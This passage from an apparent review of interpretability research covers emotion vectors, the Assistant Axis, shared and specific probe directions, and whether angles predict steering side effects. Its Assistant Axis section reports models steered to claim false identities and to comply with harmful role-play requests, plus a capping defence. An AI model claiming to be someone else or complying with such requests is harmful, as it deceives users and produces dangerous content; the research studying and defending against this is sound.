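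About 88% of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane of its foundations. Adding the other four foundations raises the share inside their span only from 0.091 to 0.109. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the remainder represents the conflict itself, so that the model represents "moral tension" before any judgement. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs in 2,048 dimensions, and noise falls almost entirely outside any given plane. Even if a dilemma's true direction were purely a combination of its foundations, a probe with a cosine of 0.6 with that direction would have just 36% of its squared length in their plane.

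Writing style probably accounts for some of the rest, since the dilemmas are short narratives while the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered all 21 directions, the dilemmas formed one group and the foundations another. After projection onto the span of the six foundations, this division disappeared and dilemmas grouped with related foundations. To isolate the effect of the conflict, one could compare dilemmas with narratives that involve the same two foundations but don't set them against each other.

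### Valence and arousal in 171 emotion vectors

With larger sets, principal components can show how the members differ as well as what they share. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics.
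2. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions.
4. They computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral text and removed those that explained half of its variance from every emotion vector.

Fear and anxiety had similar directions, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. The sign depends partly on the centring in step 3, which removes what joy and sadness have in common as emotions.

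The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and ordered the emotions from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated calm, reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence and arousal, and people had rated 45 of the 171 emotions on both. The first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

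The vectors also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and summarised its preferences with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

Other researchers repeated the analysis on open models, and valence held up much better than arousal:

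| Study | Models | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, first study | Gemma 2 27B before instruction tuning | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell, second study | six Gemma 2 models | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | 0.76 and 0.83 | 0.45 and 0.41 |

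In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) followed the original procedure closely and obtained nearly the same arousal correlation, but did not count arousal as replicated. Recomputing the principal components from only the 45 rated emotions moved arousal off the second component. This can easily happen when two components explain similar amounts of variance, here 13.4% for the second and 11.6% for the third. If the amounts were equal, any rotation of the two axes within their plane would fit the data equally well. When they are close, small changes in the data can rotate the axes a lot, so the plane is more stable than either axis. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) found that moving by one layer raised the arousal correlation from 0.50 to 0.66 in the smallest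 model.

The choice of stories mattered too. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) gave both models one set of stories written by Gemma and another by Apertus. With the Apertus stories, neither model's arousal correlation exceeded 0.21 in any layer. Valence correlations were strong with both sets, but the valence direction varied across layers. In Apertus-8B with the Apertus stories, the absolute cosine between the valence directions of any two layers was at most 0.49. They used only nine stories per emotion, so noise may explain part of this.

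### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the characters that a chatbot plays. The researchers instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response adopted the role fully or only partly, where a partial response still identified the speaker as an AI. The mean activation over each group of responses became a role vector.

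Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean over all role vectors from each one, then computed principal components. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance. The first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. Roles fell in a very similar order along this component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were harder to interpret and less similar across models.

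They then projected the model's activations when it was playing no role onto these components. This ordinary assistant fell almost at the end of the range of roles on the first component, but somewhere in the middle on each of the next nine. The first component thus seems to track how much the model behaves like its usual assistant. Part of its prominence may come from the method, because many roles supplied two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, and the responses behind those two vectors differ in how assistant-like they are.

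For steering, Lu and colleagues defined the axis as the mean for the default assistant minus the mean for the fully played roles. This contrast vector had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of every model. They recommend it over the component, which may not track the assistant in every model. Yoo and colleagues later defined the axis the same way in each language. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast vector just as a scale for measuring role-play, without assuming that it is the only possible assistant direction.

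Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to claim to be someone else. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that told them to play a villain. Without steering, these requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

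Constant steering can damage ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues also tried a method that acts only when the activation has moved too far from the assistant. With $v$ as the axis at length 1 and $\tau$ as the lowest projection allowed, they replaced the activation $h$ by

$$h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the projection is 2 and the minimum is 5, the method adds $3v$. If the projection is above 5, it adds nothing. Applying the method at several layers reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on ability tests.

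Part of the axis exists before a language model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of models without that training, the text those models generated about the speaker's job more often described a therapist or consultant and less often a religious purpose.

### Splitting a direction into a shared and a specific part

The assistant directions that Yoo and colleagues computed in different languages share a common axis but also differ. Directions for 29 of the languages had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.785, so by the formula above, a typical one has a leave-one-out cosine of 0.88 with the mean of the rest. The Chinese direction had an average cosine of 0.509 with those 29, which implies a cosine of 0.57 with their mean. It was also the longest. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant includes some rule-following, because Qwen's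 developer is Chinese and the model avoids some political topics in that language. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

The language-specific parts had a measurable effect. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests together with an instruction to play an unscrupulous character. Steering away from the assistant at a strength of 0.5 raised the rate of harmful answers from 51% to 58%. Averaged over the strengths they tried, steering with each language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering with the English axis. A minimum projection calibrated on English would also be wrong for the other 30 languages, since the default assistant fell below it in all of them.

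The simplest way to separate the two parts is to average the directions from several contexts, project each direction onto that average, and treat the remainder as specific. However, if the estimates all contain the same bias, so will the average. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, therefore propose learning both parts together. Their method, CARE, predicts whether a concept is present in an activation $h$ from context $z$ with the score

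$$\hat w_0 \cdot h + \hat w_z^{\perp} \cdot h + b$$

Here $\hat w_0$ is the shared direction, $\hat w_z^{\perp}$ is the direction specific to context $z$ and orthogonal to $\hat w_0$, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate predictions from the full score and can also reward them from the specific part alone. An optional penalty discourages shared directions that work much better in some contexts than in others. For a new context, one can use the shared part alone.

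Karlekar and colleagues tested this on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In training, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple sentences and 95% of plural ones in sentences with an extra clause, so a probe could do well by detecting the clause. They then reversed the association. The table shows accuracy at layer 10 of GPT-2.

| Direction | Same association as in training | Reversed association |
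|---|---|---|
| difference in means | 93% | 6% |
| logistic regression | 93% | 19% |
| CARE, shared part | 99% | 85% |
| CARE, shared and specific parts | 100% | 86% |

The first two methods mostly found sentence structure. The shared part of CARE also generalized to a new collection of harmful and harmless prompts, where its accuracy in Gemma-2B was 80%, compared with 67% for the best other method.

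Adding the specific part doesn't always help. In another model, Ministral-3B, it lowered accuracy from 79% to 6% when the association was reversed. The specific part can encode which label was common in its context, and the reversal changed that. However, the specific part was often more useful for steering.

We can't use CARE's directions to measure how much of a concept is shared. The shared and specific parts always have length 1, so their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction whatever the data. Karlekar and colleagues measure the importance of the specific parts by swapping them between contexts. If accuracy stays the same, the specific parts contribute nothing that depends on context. On partly artificial data with a known structure, swapping barely reduced accuracy when the shared direction contained all the information, but reduced it a lot when each context needed its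 own direction.

### Abstraction or artefact

A common axis can come from the concepts themselves, the prompts, or the contrast that defines the vectors. In the moral study, the shared neutral pool causes an overlap that is an artefact of the contrast. Leave-one-out projection can't remove this overlap because it is in every vector.

Prompts can create a common axis in a less obvious way. Suppose we derive steering vectors for two opposed ethical theories, each by telling the model to follow one and subtracting activations without that instruction. Both vectors may contain a general effect of having received an ethical instruction. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) separates the two effects by splitting the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ into their mean and half their difference:

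$$v_1 = \frac{v_1+v_2}{2} + \frac{v_1-v_2}{2}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{v_1+v_2}{2} - \frac{v_1-v_2}{2}$$

If two vectors of length 1 have cosine $c$, the part of each along their mean accounts for $(1+c)/2$ of its squared length. At a cosine of 0.8, this shared part is 90%, so only 10% distinguishes the theories. A random vector is a poor control because it contains neither the shared part nor the part specific to a theory. The opposing theory's vector also contains the shared part, so comparing the two theories' vectors shows what is specific to each.

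For emotions, the main alternative explanation is vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues expected simple word embeddings to give a similar arrangement. In the second study, Hollowell tested this by replacing the activations with the fixed vectors that each model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The first component still correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51, but the arousal correlation was at most 0.18. So a good part of the valence axis comes from the words alone, while arousal depends more on what the model's layers compute.

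Changing the stories is a limited control, because stories about grief, for example, contain similar words whatever the topic. Hollowell split the 100 topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion's vector from one half with its vector from the other half in a different model. This worked well, but simple word counts also matched about 88% of the emotions correctly.

A stronger test keeps the words almost constant and changes what they imply. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, and changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no clear difference along the emotion vectors. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, although the message contained no frightening words. This is good evidence that the "terrified" vector captures more than vocabulary.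 Projecting the same activations onto the first principal component, and repeating this with other messages that differ only in a number, would extend the test to the valence axis.

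## Testing whether angles predict behaviour

The angle between two feature directions helps us control a model only if it predicts what the model will do. We can test this directly by steering. If two directions overlap, pushing activations along one should also produce some of the other's effect.

### A one-line prediction

Let $u$ and $v$ be directions of length 1. Adding $\alpha u$ to an activation $h$ changes the readout along $v$ by

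$$v \cdot (h + \alpha u) - v \cdot h = \alpha\,(v \cdot u) = \alpha\cos(u,v)$$

With a cosine of 0.3, a push of strength 2 along $u$ raises the readout along $v$ by 0.6. This is exact at the layer where we add the push. Predicting behaviour takes a further assumption, because later layers process the activation before the model produces any text. Let $s(h)$ measure the behaviour, for example as the log odds of one answer against another. If the later layers act roughly linearly, then

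$$s(h + \alpha u) - s(h) \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot u)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $s$, which gives the rate at which $s$ changes with each entry of $h$. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the same approximation to explain why steering one SAE feature disturbs others. The cosine with $v$ predicts the change in behaviour only if $g$ points roughly along $v$. Several things can break the prediction:

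- $v$ may be a vector that the feature writes, such as a difference in means, while $g$ depends on what later layers read.
- $g$ can differ between texts, so the same push can have different effects.
- Some behaviours have a longer $g$ than others, so equal cosines need not give equal effects.
- A large push can leave the range in which the approximation holds.
- In a long answer, each changed word becomes part of the text that the model reads next.

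Even if the later layers are perfectly linear, the cosine between two steering vectors may not predict how steering along one affects the other's behaviour, because the cosine is symmetric and these effects can differ. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6, and the gradients of their behaviours are (1, -1) and (0.5, 1). Adding the first vector raises the second behaviour by 0.5, while adding the second vector lowers the first behaviour by 0.2.

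### Thirty-two semantic axes

The clearest support for the prediction comes from word meanings. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They found that three dimensions account for most of the differences: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared such ratings with the activations of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the US. It covered 360 words on 32 scales, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale.

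For each word, they averaged the model's activations over four prompts, such as a request to define the word. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites (such as good and bad, or great and terrible), subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the ten differences to get an axis. They used layer 8 in the small model and layer 40 in the large one.

The projections of the 360 words onto each scale's axis correlated with the human ratings on that scale, at above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. Two axes also tended to have a high cosine when people's ratings on the corresponding scales were strongly correlated.

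The first three principal components of the axes explained over 45% of their variance in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. Kozlowski and Boutyline compare these figures with orthogonal axes, for which three components would explain 9.4%. That baseline is too low if activations vary mainly in a few dimensions. For example, if 32 unrelated axes lay in a 45-dimensional subspace, three components would explain about a quarter of their variance. The match with people's ratings is better evidence that the overlap is meaningful. The three components spanned a similar space to those from the survey, although only the first, good–bad, closely matched its counterpart.

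Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered the models. They asked the models whether a word such as "piano" was more soft or more hard, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. At that word, they added a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the activations, scaled to a third of the activation's length. They did not steer the token where the model gives its answer, so steering could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented the word.

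The side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes, and their sign usually matched the cosine's. For example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it soft. Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B gave similar results. The side effects were about ten times smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but the effects on the steered axis were also about ten times smaller, so the 70B model's axes were not necessarily more independent.

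In Qwen3 1.7B, many side effects looked close to zero because the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Doubling the odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only 2%. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured changes in log odds instead, the side effects no longer clustered near zero.

The test doesn't show how much of the relationship comes from the good–bad axis alone. If most of the 32 axes have a good–bad component, steering along any of them makes a word seem better or worse, which could produce much of the pattern. Repeating the experiment with that component removed from every axis would show whether the angles between the resulting axes also predict side effects.

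### Sixty-seven behaviours

The cosine does much worse at predicting side effects on whole answers. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

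Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of five alternatives, including whitened cosines, explained 23%.

Part of the problem is the asymmetry described above, which no symmetric measure of similarity can predict. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

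Ong and colleagues obtained better predictions by treating the steered and measured behaviours differently. They fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts activations four to five layers after the steering layer, and a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour at the later layer. They used only unsteered answers to fit the map and probes. The predicted effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is $r_j \cdot Wv_i$. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting. The ranges cover three models and two ways of leaving behaviours out.

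| Prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| cosine between steering vectors | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| whitened cosine | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| probe applied directly to the steering vector | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| probe applied after the linear map | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| probe applied to the measured change in activation | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| repeat measurement of the side effects | 0.79 to 0.91 |

Replacing the linear map with the true change in activation improved the predictions only slightly, so most of the remaining error came from the probes and from whatever happens after the layer they read. The method was more useful for predicting the signs of side effects. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be strongest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

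The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared axes of the same kind and measured a choice between two words. Ong and colleagues measured free-form answers, where one change can affect many scores. In their data, one pattern, which mostly separates elaborate answers from terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. Neither study tested which difference matters.

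How useful angles are for predicting the effects of SAE features depends on the model. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was decoder crowding, a feature's average absolute cosine with its nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was the total size of the decoder vector's direct effect on token scores, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46.

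### Removing the overlap before steering

If overlap causes side effects, removing it should reduce them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four values that an answer about climate change might emphasise: accuracy, economics and technology, social justice, and future generations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the steering vectors for these values had pairwise cosines of 0.70 to 0.85.

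Let the columns of $D$ be the steering vectors, scaled to length 1, and let $w$ list the emphasis each value should receive. Steering with $Dw$ changes the projections onto the vectors by $Gw$, where $G = D^\top D$ is the Gram matrix. Steering with $DG^{-1}w$ changes them by exactly $w$. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.8, the corrected push for the first is 2.78 times the first vector minus 2.22 times the second. This push raises the projection onto the first vector by 1 and leaves the projection onto the second unchanged. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is (1, -4/3), the probe vector in the earlier two-feature example.

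Pan and colleagues ran their main test on Llama-3.2-3B. For each of 200 questions, a judge model compared the steered and unsteered answers and chose the one that emphasised a given value more.

| Steering | Steered answer chosen, target value | Steered answer chosen, other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

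The correction made steering more specific, but the results don't fit the geometric explanation well. With such high cosines, uncorrected steering should have raised the other values almost as much as the target, but they stayed at chance. They then fell to 43% with the correction, which should have left them at 50%. Answers had a maximum length, so emphasising one value may have left less room for the others. The gain in specificity was also much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

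Other attempts to remove overlap had mixed results. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making steering vectors orthogonal reduces interference between them but doesn't eliminate it. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making the vectors for five personality traits strictly orthogonal substantially weakened their effects. If the vectors overlap because the traits have something in common, removing the overlap can also remove part of what makes each vector work.

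### Recovered directions that never fire

A high cosine can also be misleading evidence that an SAE has found a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this on a toy model of superposition that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained two SAEs, each with 128 entries, on the toy model's activations. The good SAE kept four entries active per input and had a decoder vector close to every feature's direction. The poor SAE kept 13 active and reconstructed the activations more accurately, but in the first runs it had a close decoder vector for only about a tenth of the features. Bal matched each true feature to the decoder vector with the highest absolute cosine.

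To measure the causal effect of a match, Bal activated one true feature alone, set the matched SAE entry to zero, and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. Across both SAEs, the logarithm of this ratio, called the ablation specificity, had a correlation of 0.66 with the cosine, so better-matched directions usually had more specific effects.

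The exceptions were mostly entries that never fired. The cosine compares a feature with an entry's decoder vector, but the encoder determines whether the entry fires. In these SAEs, an entry also had to have one of the 4 or 13 highest scores to fire. An entry can therefore have the right decoder vector and still never respond to the feature, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing.

In the poor SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22 features. Bal's abstract describes these 77% as features that had passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the 17 are a share of all the matches, and Bal mentions only one of them as passing. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results exactly reproducible:

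| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| features matched with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| of these, matched to an entry that never fired | 2 | 3 |
| correlation of cosine with log specificity, for entries that fired | 0.86 | 0.47 |

All five failures in the table came from pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine of -0.9998, and the good SAE learned one entry for both. That entry's decoder vector pointed along feature 1, so the entry fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Ignoring the sign of the cosine made the entry look like an almost perfect match for both features. A signed cosine would have excluded all five matches.

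The same entries still worked for steering. Subtracting the decoder vector raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. An SAE direction can be useless for detecting a feature but very effective for producing it, so detection and steering need separate tests.

It isn't clear how common such failures are in real models. Bal repeated the test with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5 on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts passed, and one of their entries never fired.

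### When individual differences agree

Angles can also help to predict whether a steering vector will work at all. A difference-in-means vector computed from pairs of examples is the average of many individual differences, which may point in similar directions or mostly cancel out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether the similarity of these directions predicts how well steering works, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

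For each question, Braun recorded the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat with the answer that showed the behaviour and with the answer that didn't, then took the difference. Braun used the mean of 250 of these differences as the steering vector, and measured agreement as the average cosine between the individual differences and this mean. Braun then steered the model on 500 other questions and measured the change in the log odds of the two answers.

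Steering had the intended effect on average, but it moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

The vector lengths show how much agreement varied between behaviours. An individual difference vector was about twice as long as the mean difference vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the individual vectors were equally long, the average cosine between pairs of them would be about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and at most 0.06 for the least steerable.

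Higher agreement doesn't always mean better steering. Braun also tried prompts with instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These made the individual differences agree much more, but steering was no more reliable. This is probably because every difference then contained the effect of the same instruction, so part of the agreement was unrelated to how the model represents the behaviour. The measure is most useful for comparing behaviours under the same kind of prompt. The evidence is correlational and comes from a single model.

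The different prompts gave vectors for the same behaviour with cosines as low as 0.07, but they steered about equally well on average. This is possible under the linear approximation because only the part of a steering vector along the gradient changes the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment hardly changed their effects. If the original vectors also had length 1, each had a cosine of 0.71 with its modified version. So a low cosine between two steering vectors isn't evidence that they do different things.

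### Orthogonal does not mean independent

A cosine of 0 between two directions doesn't make their readouts statistically independent. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, give the example of a point drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere. In three dimensions, its coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the readouts along three orthogonal directions. With a radius of 1, they satisfy

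$$x^2 + y^2 + z^2 = 1$$

Without knowing $x$, the chance that $y$ exceeds 0.5 in magnitude is 50%. If $x$ is 0.9, then $y$ can't exceed 0.44 in magnitude, so the chance is zero. The two readouts are therefore dependent, but they are uncorrelated because $y$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever $x$ is.

This dependence almost disappears when points are drawn uniformly from a sphere in thousands of dimensions. The correlation between the squares of two coordinates is $-1/(d-1)$, which is -0.5 in three dimensions and about -0.0002 in 4,096. Real features can depend on each other much more strongly. If French texts in a dataset are always formal and other texts never are, the readouts for French and formality are perfectly correlated even if their directions are orthogonal.

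Readouts can also be independent when the cosine isn't 0. Suppose every activation has the form $(a,\ b - a)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent. The dot product with (1, 0) is $a$ and the dot product with (1, 1) is $b$, so the readouts are independent even though the directions have a cosine of 0.71.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that orthogonal directions can still affect each other through later layers, so orthogonality does not guarantee causal independence. For example, suppose a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ from an activation $(x, y)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 changes nothing if $y$ is 0, but raises the output by 1 if $y$ is 1. The directions for $x$ and $y$ are orthogonal, yet the effect of steering along one depends on the activation's value along the other.

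A common safety check is to compare a steering vector with the model's refusal direction and take a low cosine as a sign that the vector won't weaken refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal. Testing whether a steering vector weakens refusal requires steering the model with it and counting the refusals.
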